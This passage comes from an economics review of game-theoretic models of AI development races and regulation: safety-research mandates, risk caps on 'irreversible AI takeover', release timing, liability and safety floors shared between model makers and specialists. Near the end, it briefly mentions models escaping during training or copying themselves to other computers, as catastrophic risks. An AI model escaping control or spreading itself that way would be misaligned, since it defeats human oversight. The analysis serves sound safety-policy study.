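Another simplification may make the mandate look better than it is. Gan treats the safety share as a fixed input and counts all of it as real safety research. The model therefore leaves out gaming of audits and displacement, so 53.6 percent is what a safety minimum achieves if developers comply in good faith.

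The gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent exaggerates the advantage of limiting speed, because the lower figure applies only if developers can take years longer. Few governments would allow that while foreign rivals kept going. If the rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months and the safety share stays at 5 percent, the risk is 47 percent, not much lower than with the safety minimum alone. Combining the two rules, with a 25 percent safety share and a 12-month delay, lowers the risk to about 16 percent in Gan's formulas. The safety minimum raises the rate of learning, the delay allows more time for it, and developers can no longer respond by speeding up.

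### One developer slows down, or everyone publishes

One careful developer can't do much by itself. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction from holding all three to the same share. Most of this comes from the careful developer's own system, since the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if its rivals hadn't responded. If the developer cuts its share only to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent and the risk is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three had cut to 10 percent.

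Adding a speed pledge to the accord wouldn't be enough without a penalty, because in this model too each developer would gain by breaking its promise.

Gan also finds that the race would slow as much as under a common rule if every developer immediately published all its capability findings. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would move all of them closer to danger, so each would have the same reasons to go slowly as the industry as a whole. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. Publishing the results of safety audits, by contrast, wouldn't by itself let a lagging developer catch up.

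### How much depends on the inputs

The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies all come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan's results are therefore best read as showing what follows if such numbers are roughly right.

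Gan also refits the model to a 25 percent risk at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, so coordination removes 21 percentage points instead of 69. The value of a month at racing speed drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, still nearly seven times what developers lose per month when they wait together.

The reason for racing also changes. At 75 percent, removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and coordination if done first, but 39 percent if developers already count all the danger their own research adds, for an average of 65 percent. At 25 percent, the average is only 44 percent, and the ordinary externality accounts for more of the gap.

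The model can't be fitted if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent. Delay then removes so little danger that developers would put more than half their computing power into research even with no prize to win. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimates of the risk below that threshold, at 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than a general estimate, which includes futures without such a takeoff. That is reasonable, but someone who thinks the risk is under 10 percent even at full speed can't learn much from the model.

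The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Packing the same danger into less time makes each month riskier, so hurrying through looks safer than it does with a longer period. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest unchanged instead of refitting it, developers facing a 9- or 12-month period put 95 percent of their computing power into research. Developers still race in these cases, but the model can't explain why they would stop at 50 percent.

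The most important assumption is that safety research works. Gan set the productivity of that research to match another AI Futures Project judgment, that a good system of risk assessment would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety knowledge didn't grow at all, waiting would only lengthen exposure to the risk, and even developers acting together wouldn't slow down.

### When rivals can respond to each other

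In Gan's model, developers choose one research share and keep it throughout. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can change speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily, representing progress in alignment research or institutional readiness. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once the leader passes it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

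In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant rate λ. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The safety threshold advances at a fraction g of full speed. "Pacing" means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing together can't last.
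- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and g is one half. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by 5 percentage points a year, so both prefer racing if the hazard is below 5 percent. At a hazard of 7 percent, both would prefer that they both pace. But a firm that slows down while its rival races loses 10 points of growth, so both will race if each expects the other to. Above 10 percent, even a firm whose rival never slows would gain by keeping to the threshold for a while.

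In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2 percent, because firms that pace themselves are already moving almost at full speed and have little to gain by racing. In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes racing developers go faster. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's threshold marks how far a firm can go without any danger, while Gan's developers are always in some danger and weigh a little more of it against a better chance at the prize. Audits that improve safety research would help more in a world like Fudenberg and Koh's, where developers can recognise a safe level and are willing to stay near it.

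Outside auditors might also help by letting rivals see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. Their formula implies that pacing can survive if progress stays hidden for no more than about ten and a half months, given the growth rates above, a hazard of 6 percent and firms that discount future profits by 30 percent a year. An evaluator who works inside each company and reports its progress could shorten the time it stays hidden. The accord's auditors could do this only if rivals learned of their findings, which the accord doesn't require. Below the lower cutoff, the firms race even if they can see all of each other's progress.

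### Capping each company's risk

The AI Futures Project proposes a more direct remedy, in which the government limits the risk each company may take. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from a company's operations over a coming period, including from developing unreleased models. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to stay below a limit, such as a 1 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover per month. A company could go faster when it had good evidence of safety. Unlike a simple limit on speed, this would also give it a reason to use safer but less efficient methods.

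Even under such a cap, three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a total risk of about 42 percent in 18 months, close to the 40 percent in the AI Futures Project's example. If the cap slowed them so that the period lasted 30 months, the total could reach almost 60 percent. A government that wanted to limit total catastrophic risk would therefore need to lower the monthly limit as the period lengthened. The AI Futures Project calls the cap's risk level enormously high and contrasts it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose the level as roughly what the United States might achieve alone while staying ahead of China.

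The cap would depend heavily on the assessors. Existing outside reviews, such as one by METR, don't put a number on the risk. Companies would press assessors to call their systems safe, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project also worries that a monthly limit would reward companies for keeping near-term danger low without giving them enough reason to do long-term safety research. It considers a well-run risk cap the best system, but admits that a badly run one could replace rules that are harder to game.

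Its simpler alternative would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety share. A company that used that share to build better models would therefore also help its competitors. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent while everyone learned how to run the system.

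It assumes that the safety work would also produce some capability progress, equivalent to another 5 percent of computing power. With this split, and a research share of 10 percent to account for that progress, Gan's formulas give a takeoff period of about 28 months and a risk of about 19 percent. The ten-month delay is shorter than the roughly one year that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American development stopped completely.

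## Deciding when to release: required tests, waiting periods and quality standards

Most testing laws apply at release, so they affect when a developer releases a system as well as how careful the developer is. Releasing early brings in revenue sooner and may win customers from rivals, but it leaves less time to find out whether the system is safe.

### Testing on a small group first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model one developer over two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or only to a limited group, which they call beta testing. A larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but the system can also do harm during the test. In the second, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

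Suppose a system is worth 10 in each period to each of a million people (all the numbers here are invented). There is a 10 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case each user causes 2,000 of harm to the rest of society. Releasing it to everyone at once would do expected harm of 200 per user for a benefit of 10. A test on 100,000 people would certainly reveal whether it is harmful, and a test on µ people has a probability of √(µ/100,000) of doing so. The best test size for society is the µ that maximises

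9,000,000 · √(µ/100,000) − 190·µ

The first part is the chance of learning whether the system is safe, multiplied by the expected long-run value of releasing it only if it is safe. The second part is the expected net harm to society during the test. The best test uses about 5,600 people and has a 24 percent chance of revealing whether the system is safe. If the test reveals nothing, the system is still too risky to release.

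An unregulated developer would skip this test and release to everyone immediately, because it suffers the harm only as one member of the public. A law that requires the test changes only the first period. If the test shows that the system is harmful, the developer can still earn 10 per user by releasing it. Mandatory testing is therefore not enough unless somebody can block the release or the developer has its own reason to act on a bad result.

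Liability can give developers that reason. Even without a testing law, a developer that must pay for all the harm and agrees with society about the risk would choose the 5,600-person test and withdraw a harmful system. But developers may be more optimistic than society. The table shows what a fully liable developer would do in the example.

| Developer's estimate of the chance of harm | People in its first release |
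|---|---|
| 10% | 5,600 |
| 5% | 27,900 |
| 1% | 100,000 |
| 0.5% or less | Everyone |

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a tax on expected harm, set higher for optimists. The tax would work if the regulator knew each developer's beliefs, but developers could pay less by pretending to be pessimists.

Limited liability makes companies more willing to release risky systems. Suppose a test goes well but leaves a 1 percent chance that the system is harmful. Expected harm is then 20 per user, twice what the system is worth. A company that can't pay out more than its revenue of 10 per user expects to pay only 0.1, so it releases the system.

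The proposed solution is a two-stage rule. The regulator first limits how many people may use the system, then uses the results to approve or block a full release. In the example, even the most optimistic developer would sell to the 5,600 people allowed and no more, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The rule also works under limited liability.

This is the best outcome by the regulator's own estimate of the risk. If the developer's estimate is right instead, the limit is too strict. The result also assumes that the developer can withdraw a system after testing it. If it can't, the test can't inform any later decision, and Guerreiro and colleagues would forbid any release whose expected harm exceeds its benefit. That case matters for catastrophes because a system that has copied itself to other people's computers is hard to withdraw.

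In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) were more critical of the same rule. They also let the developer choose how novel a system to build, and found that testing with regulatory approval leads it to build one that is too novel. Suppose a modest system is worth 10 per user and causes harm of 1, while a novel one is worth 14 and causes harm of 12 with a probability of 90 percent and 20 otherwise. The regulator approves any system that is worth more than the harm it causes, so the novel one passes nine times in ten. The developer builds the novel system because it earns 12.6 on average, compared with 10 for the modest one, but society ends up only 1.8 better off on average instead of 9.

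If the developer also has to pay for the harm, it earns 9 from the modest system and 1.8 from the novel one, so it builds the modest one. In the 2023 version, required testing plus liability gives the best outcome whenever testing is worthwhile, even if liability is limited to revenue. Limited liability is enough in that version because the test reveals the harm exactly, whereas some uncertainty remains in the 2026 version.

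Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had already dropped the choice of novelty and switched to recommending the two-stage rule. The newer result takes the system as given, so it doesn't refute the older one. A government that worries about what developers build and when they release it has reason to want both approval and liability.

### How a rival brings the release forward

When two developers compete, releasing second is a disadvantage. Economists call this a preemption game, and Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole published the classic analysis in 1985. Each firm plans to release slightly before the other, so the planned date keeps getting earlier until releasing first is worth no more than waiting and releasing second.

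Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies this to AI. Two equal firms improve their systems over time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. In Qi's numerical example, quality after t years is 1 − e⁻ᵗ (taking a year as the unit of time), the first firm gets 70 percent of the market and the second 30 percent. Money loses value at 10 percent a year, so a firm's payoff is

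e^(−0.1t) · (1 − e⁻ᵗ) · market share

A firm with no rival would release after 2.40 years, when further improvement is no longer worth the delay. A firm that has already lost the race would also wait until then, since it has nobody left to beat, so its payoff from coming second is the same in every row of the table.

| First release (years) | Quality | Payoff from going first | Payoff from coming second |
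|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.501 | 0.215 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.400 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.262 | 0.215 |
| 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.151 | 0.215 |

If both firms planned to release at 2.40 years, they would split the market and get 0.358 each. Either could get almost 0.501 by releasing a day earlier, so the other would plan to release a day before that. The release dates stop moving earlier at 0.38 years, because releasing any sooner is worse than coming second.

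Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38 years, but this doesn't follow from the payoffs. If they released together, each would get 0.153, and either could get 0.215 by waiting until 2.40 years. In equilibrium, one firm releases at 0.38 years and the other at 2.40.

Qi also assumes that higher-quality systems are safer, and sets the harm from each release at (1 − quality)². The early system then causes harm of 0.464, compared with 0.008 for the late one. If extra development time also made systems more dangerous, as in Trammell's model, waiting would benefit society less than these figures imply.

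### A minimum quality or a minimum wait

In Qi's example, the best time for both firms to release is 2.64 years, when quality is 0.93. A minimum quality standard at that level produces this outcome, because neither firm may release earlier and neither gains by waiting longer. Charging each firm for the expected harm delays the first release only from 0.38 to 0.78 years, because the firm still benefits from being first even after taking the harm into account.

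Qi argues that a mandatory waiting period is worse than no rule. In Qi's version, a firm must announce that its system is finished and freeze it before the wait begins, much as a drug company can't change a drug's formula while officials are reviewing it. Qi argues that firms would then race to announce. With a wait of 0.19 years, they would announce at 0.19 years instead of 0.38 and still release at 0.38, but quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

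The fall in quality contradicts Qi's own payoffs. A firm that announced at a quality of 0.19 would get about 0.118, but it would get 0.211 by letting its rival go first, so no firm would announce that early. The wait delays everyone's income equally, so it reduces the payoffs from going first and second by the same proportion, and they are still equal at 0.38. Firms therefore announce when they would otherwise have released, and the public gets the same system later.

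Qi's effect could return if firms face a deadline that the law doesn't change. Suppose a foreign rival will release in June regardless of domestic law. A domestic firm that faces a three-month wait must then freeze its system in March to beat the rival, and loses three months of improvement.

If firms may keep improving their systems during the wait, Qi expects release to move back by the length of the wait and quality to rise. But if announcing a release doesn't lock anything in, a short wait changes nothing, because both firms can announce on the first day of development and the wait will be over before either wants to release. A wait longer than 0.38 years does raise the quality of the first system, because nobody can release until it ends.

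The table compares the rules, using Qi's payoffs and the corrected equilibrium. Total harm is the sum over both systems.

| Rule | First release (years) | Second release (years) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.47 |
| Wait of 0.5 years, system frozen | 0.88 | 2.90 | 0.47 |
| Wait of 0.2 years, improvement allowed | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.47 |
| Wait of 1 year, improvement allowed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
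| Minimum quality of 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Minimum quality of 0.93 | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.01 |

The fifth row shows that a weak quality standard can backfire. Without a rule, the second firm gives up on being first and releases a much safer system two years later. A standard of 0.46 stops its rival from getting far ahead, so the second firm now does better by releasing at the same time and sharing the market. This makes the first system safer but the second much more dangerous. In this example, only a standard above about 0.51 is sure to reduce total harm. The weak standard would look like a success on the winner-only measure, which counts just the first system.

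A one-year wait and a minimum quality of 0.63 have the same effect here only because time alone determines quality. Real developers may use a waiting period for something other than improving quality, whereas a standard makes them reach the required level however long it takes. Qi adds that a standard also lets developers respond to bad news. If progress is slower than expected, a developer under a standard keeps working, while one whose system is frozen for review can't use what it learns.

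Like a risk limit, a quality standard depends on good measurement. Qi points to the European Union's repeated delays in writing technical standards for its AI Act, and warns that a standard nobody can define precisely may amount to a delay. A waiting period is at least easy to enforce. It could also help if others use the time to, for example, repair software that a new AI model can attack, but Qi's model does not include this possibility.

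### Too early or too late

In Qi's model, a firm learns nothing from its rival's release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let firms learn from a rival's release and find that competition can also make firms hold back their releases.

Two firms each have a system that may be unsafe. Either can release its system in the first period. Release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it in the second period if it isn't. A firm that doesn't release early runs a private test instead. The test never fails a safe system, but may miss an unsafe one. If only one firm releases early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other joins.

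The table works through two cases with their formulas. A safe system with the whole market earns its owner 1 per period, an unsafe one loses its owner 1, and firms that share the market split these amounts. The two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. In the first case, the chance that they are unsafe is 55 percent, the test is perfect, and an early firm keeps 80 percent of the market. In the second, the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent, the test catches 70 percent of unsafe systems, and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market.

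| | Big head start, perfect test | Small head start, weaker test |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's payoff if both release early | 0.175 | 0.100 |
| Each firm's payoff if both wait | 0.225 | 0.047 |
| Payoff from releasing early alone | 0.260 | 0.040 |
| Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Chance of an accident if both release early | 55% | 60% |
| Chance of an accident if both wait | 0% | 31% |

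In the first case, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and get 0.175 each, when they could have had 0.225. A law requiring both to complete the test first would remove the accident risk and raise both firms' profits.

In the second case, a firm whose rival releases early would rather wait, because it can learn from the rival's experience whether its own system is safe. Releasing alone is also slightly worse for a firm than if both wait. So neither firm releases, although both would earn more if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

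It is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. Waiting cuts the chance of an accident from 60 to 31 percent, but the firms ignore most of the harm an accident would do to others. When that harm is large, Choi and colleagues find that society usually does best if neither firm releases in the first period. The free-riding then benefits the public, and a law requiring the test would change nothing because both firms already choose it.

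Whether the problem is premature release or too little entry depends mainly on the head start and the risk. Suppose the two periods count equally and an unsafe system costs as much as a safe one earns. Premature release can then occur when an early firm keeps more than λ/(2 − 2λ) of the market, where λ is the chance that a system is unsafe. This threshold is 61 percent at a risk of 55 percent, and 75 percent at a risk of 60 percent. With a smaller head start, the likely problem is too little entry. Above a risk of about 73 percent, neither firm releases early, which also maximises their joint profit.

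These thresholds assume that firms settle on the better outcome when two are possible, which they may not. In the first case, suppose the safety of the two systems is uncorrelated. Both firms waiting is now an equilibrium, but so is both releasing early. A firm that releases early has a smaller expected first-period loss if its rival does the same, because the two share the market and therefore the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. As the correlation rises, a firm with a safe system is more likely to face a safe competitor later, which makes a head start more valuable. Above a correlation of about 0.53, releasing early is each firm's best choice whatever it expects the other to do.

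Liability can correct the firms' shared incentives but doesn't remove the race between them. Choi and colleagues would set liability at D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of profit. This is less than the full harm because a firm doesn't collect the full benefit either. Even at this level, each firm still wants a head start, so Choi and colleagues suggest reducing that advantage and the similarity between systems. They doubt that governments can do much about either, and therefore see a case for direct regulation based on risk assessment.

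### Releasing at an expected loss

As in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, developers in David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* may race even though they expect to lose by it. Let V be the value of a working system, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each developer, I the cost of release and S the runner-up's share of the value. The payoffs are

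- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

Take V = 25, π = 0.8, D = 100, I = 8 and S = 0.1. The leader expects −10 and the follower −18, so a developer would rather lead despite expecting a loss. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −30 and −38, and leading is still better by 8. Tan calls the range of V where developers prefer to lead at an expected loss the "suicide region". With D at 100, this region runs from 12.5, above which leading beats following, to 38.9, above which a release is worthwhile in itself. With D at 200, the upper limit rises to 66.7. In this model, a worse catastrophe widens this region and doesn't discourage the race.

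The argument depends on what a developer thinks its rival will do if it waits. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given, so the choice is between leading and following. If the rival would also wait, releasing is worth −10 and waiting is worth 0, so waiting is better. Let w be the chance that the rival releases if the developer doesn't. Waiting is then worth −18w, so the developer releases only if w is above 56 percent. When D is 200, w has to be above 79 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter release when the rival's response is uncertain, because the developer has to be more confident that the rival would release anyway. Tan's result is best read as applying to the last stage of a race, when each side is convinced that the other is about to release.

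A common quality standard can take developers out of this region. If both must reach a 95 percent chance of safety, the leader's expected payoff at V = 25 becomes 8.4, and the suicide region shrinks from 12.5–38.9 to 10.5–15.2. A short wait helps much less. In Tan's model, safety research reduces the chance of failure by a fixed proportion each month. If it takes a year to reach an 80 percent chance of safety, one more month raises it only to about 82.5 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about ten more months.

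Tan prefers to change the payoffs. Liability that falls only on the developer that released the system doesn't cancel out. In the example, an extra liability of more than 40 would make following better than leading, if the developer could pay it. Sharing the prize instead makes losing less bad. If the runner-up received about 42 percent of the value, the suicide region would disappear.

A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the saviour premium. If the developer thinks the rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, following is worth about −28 instead of −18, and the advantage of leading grows from 8 to 18. In this case, a worse catastrophe makes the developer more eager to go first. If both developers believe their own system is the safer one, at least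 one of them is wrong. A common standard would remove the premium by making both systems equally safe, provided each developer trusts the other's test results.

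## A minimum safety standard shared between model makers and the firms that adapt their models

Many AI products come from two firms that work in sequence, unlike the rival developers who race to release. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes, for example, usually starts with a general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude and adapts it to medicine. Both firms can make the product safer, and a law can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model how the two firms respond and find that a low standard for only the firm that adapts the model can leave the finished product less safe than no standard.

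### How the two firms share the work

The model maker first chooses how much to invest in the model's performance and safety. The specialist, the firm that adapts the model, can then add to both but can't reduce either. Revenue rises with the performance and safety of the finished product, and the firms split it in fixed shares. Each firm pays for its own work, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If either firm pulls out, there is no product and both get nothing.

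Safety here means investment, measured on an index, that lowers the probability or severity of harm. A floor on the specialist sets a minimum for the finished product, whichever firm did the work, while a floor on the model maker applies only to the model it hands over.

In the first draft of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) solve a simpler version in which only safety matters. Write a for the safety of the model when the specialist receives it, and b for the safety of the finished product. Let each unit of final safety bring in revenue of 1, split equally. The payoffs are

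- model maker: b/2 − a²
- specialist: b/2 − (b − a)²

The solution starts with the specialist, which moves last. A little more safety earns it 1/2 per unit and costs it 2(b − a) per unit, so it stops when b − a = 1/4, whatever level of safety it receives. The model maker can therefore foresee that each unit it adds will raise final safety by one unit. A little more safety earns the model maker 1/2 per unit and costs it 2a per unit, so it stops at a = 1/4. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm's payoff is 3/16, or about 0.188.

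### How a floor on the specialist lowers safety

Suppose a law requires the finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4. This minimum seems harmless because the product already reaches 0.5.

But the model maker can now do no safety work and leave the specialist to reach 0.4 by itself. The specialist would earn 0.2 and spend 0.16, so its payoff would drop to 0.04, but it would stay in business. The model maker would also earn 0.2 and spend nothing, which is better than its previous payoff of 0.188, so it drops its safety work. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the specialist obeys the law and does more safety work than before.

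The model maker could gain this way only because the law requires the specialist to make up the shortfall. Without the law, if the model maker had done nothing, the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the model maker would have earned 0.125.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to food safety. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient but their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers have a reason to relax their own checks.

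The table applies the same formulas to other floors.

| Floor on model maker | Floor on finished product | Model maker's part | Specialist's part | Final safety | Model maker's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
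| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If the finished product must meet a safety floor f, the model maker can do no work and still earn f/2. When f is above 0.375, this is more than the 3/16 it would otherwise earn. A floor between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore reduces safety from its original level of 0.5, by up to a quarter. A floor of 0.5 or more can't leave safety below 0.5 if the specialist complies. A floor of 0.3 has no effect, because the model maker would lose more revenue by doing no work than it would save.

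More generally, a floor backfires if it is below the safety level the firms would reach without it and the model maker does better when the specialist only just meets the floor. Laufer and colleagues call a floor "weak" when it is at or below the unregulated level. A floor exactly at that level leaves final safety unchanged.

A high minimum standard for the specialist alone does raise safety. When the minimum is 1, the model maker does just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and takes all the profit. When the minimum is above 2, the firms would lose money on the product, so they abandon it.

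A floor on the model maker alone can't lower final safety. The specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so forcing the model maker from 0.25 up to 0.4 raises final safety to 0.65. If buyers paid less for each further unit of safety, the specialist would add less to a safer model, but the finished product would still be safer than before. However, such a floor can raise final safety to at most 0.93, because the model maker would lose money and quit if the floor were above about 0.68.

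Mandated testing rules for frontier systems, such as Article 55 of the EU AI Act, apply to the model maker. A weak rule of this kind may achieve little, but it doesn't give the model maker a reason to leave its safety work to someone else. That risk comes from laws that regulate only the uses of AI.

### How general the result is

In the safety-only version with quadratic costs, Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. In the example, if the model maker gets 10 percent of the revenue, only floors between 0.475 and 0.5 backfire. If it gets 90 percent, the range starts at about 0.29, because the model maker has more safety work that it can cut.

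There is always some floor that backfires, because a floor can limit how much revenue the model maker loses when it cuts its safety work. Without a floor, cutting that work from 0.25 to 0.23 lowers final safety from 0.5 to 0.48. The model maker loses 0.01 of revenue and saves slightly less than 0.01 in costs, so the cut isn't worthwhile. With a floor of 0.49, final safety can fall only to 0.49, so the model maker loses just 0.005 of revenue for the same saving. It therefore makes the cut, and it gains even more by cutting its work to zero.

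The published paper extends the proof to firms that invest in performance as well. It holds for quadratic costs as long as both firms would put something into both performance and safety without a law. For each firm, let c_p and c_s be the costs of performance and safety, r_p and r_s the revenue each brings in, and c the extra cost of doing both together. The condition is

c < the smallest of √(c_p·c_s), c_p·r_s/r_p and c_s·r_p/r_s

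This covers cases where work on performance makes safety cheaper, cases where the two are unrelated, and cases where they get in each other's way a little. If they interfere so much that a firm would choose only one of them, the proof doesn't apply. (In a revised draft, Laufer and colleagues (2025) state the theorem with a floor just below the model maker's own level of safety. In the example that would be just below 0.25, where a floor has no effect. The proof needs a floor just below the final level, 0.5.)

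The theorem shows only that some floor backfires, and the loss is tiny near the unregulated level. To see how much of the range is affected, Laufer and colleagues solved the game for 105,651 pairs of floors, up to 1.25 on the model maker and 2.5 on the finished product. Costs and revenue were the same for performance and safety, and the firms split the revenue equally. The formulas for this case imply that just under 1 percent of that range backfires. But most of the range consists of strong floors, and among pairs where the floor on the finished product is below 0.5, one in six backfires.

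Firms might also renegotiate their shares once they know the law. Laufer and colleagues tested this with 49,686 games and three ways of bargaining, and found some backfiring under each. They describe these cases as a narrow set with modest effects on safety. In the safety-only example, if the firms agree on the split that maximizes their total payoff, the range of floors that backfire shrinks from 0.375–0.5 to about 0.44–0.5. At a floor of 0.49, the model maker takes about 88 percent of the revenue and does half the safety work.

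Nobody has checked whether real model makers behave like this. Laufer and colleagues present their findings as showing what is possible, and Laufer says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

The range of floors that backfire is narrow, but lawmakers could easily choose a floor within it. A floor slightly below current practice is attractive because most firms already meet it and few will lobby against it. An easy precaution is to also require the model maker to keep doing what it already does. In the example, a floor of 0.25 on the model maker prevents every backfire. Even a floor of 0.2 on the model maker helps, leaving only floors between 0.455 and 0.5 on the finished product that backfire.

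### How floors on both firms can help everyone

Each firm in the example pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half of the revenue the work brings in, so both do too little, even judged only by their own payoffs. Their total payoff is highest when each contributes 0.5, for a final safety of 1. Each would then get 0.25 instead of 0.188.

The model maker and the specialist can't reach this outcome by agreement. If the model maker keeps its promise and contributes 0.5, the specialist does best by contributing only 0.25. The specialist's payoff is then 0.313 and the model maker's is 0.125, which is less than the model maker would get without the agreement. The model maker expects this, so it doesn't make the extra contribution.

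A law that requires a safety level of 0.5 from the model maker and 1 from the finished product solves the problem. The model maker can invest because the specialist can't back out. Safety doubles, and both firms' payoffs rise by a third. Laufer and colleagues call this using regulation as a commitment device, and suggest it may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation, much as Bueno de Mesquita suggested for companies in a race.

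They prove that, when performance is included, floors slightly above the unregulated levels raise both firms' payoffs in many of the same cases. The proof excludes cases where work on performance makes safety much cheaper, since the market may already encourage enough of both. In their simulations with bargaining, floors that benefit both firms cover a wider range than floors that backfire.

In the example, a floor of 1 on the finished product alone would make it as safe as floors on both firms would. But floors on both firms achieve that safety more cheaply and leave the specialist with a profit.

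### Would the same thing happen with catastrophic risk?

In this model, firms invest in safety because buyers pay for it. Hospitals will pay for software that doesn't invent symptoms, but they have less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers build weapons. If nobody pays for a kind of safety and firms don't value it themselves, firms provide none of it, so a minimum standard can't make things worse.

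A floor is more likely to help if buyers pay little for safety. In the version where performance also earns money, unregulated safety is 0.05 if safety brings in a tenth as much per unit as performance. A floor of 0.4 on the specialist then raises safety eightfold, though the same floor lowered it when buyers valued safety highly. The specialist can afford this because performance still brings in revenue.

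However, model makers have other reasons to take care, including the losses they would suffer in a catastrophe. These losses work like revenue in the formulas because they make each unit of final safety worth something to the firm. A weak safety floor for specialists could therefore do the most harm where model makers already do a lot of voluntary safety work.

The model also assumes that a unit of safety is equally good whichever firm provides it. Laufer doubts that this holds in practice, since a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses that it inherits from the underlying model. If a test gives the specialist full credit for work that doesn't reach those weaknesses, even a strong floor can reduce true safety. Suppose the specialist's work is half as effective as measured. Without a law, the true safety of the product in the first example is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. A floor of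 0.6 leads the model maker to cut its part to 0.05 and the specialist to raise its part to 0.55. Measured safety rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but true safety falls to about 0.33.

A model maker may still leave safety to a specialist that is bad at it, because the specialist bears the cost. If safety work costs the specialist ten times as much as the model maker, the safety level without regulation is 0.275, and any floor between about 0.16 and 0.275 backfires. Such a floor can reduce safety by up to about 42 percent, compared with 25 percent when the costs are equal.

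Some dangers don't involve the specialist. A thief could steal the model from the model maker's computers, or the model could escape during training. A minimum standard for finished medical software doesn't cover these dangers, so it gives the model maker no direct reason to do less about them. It could still reduce protection indirectly if the model maker's work on product safety also helped to prevent them.

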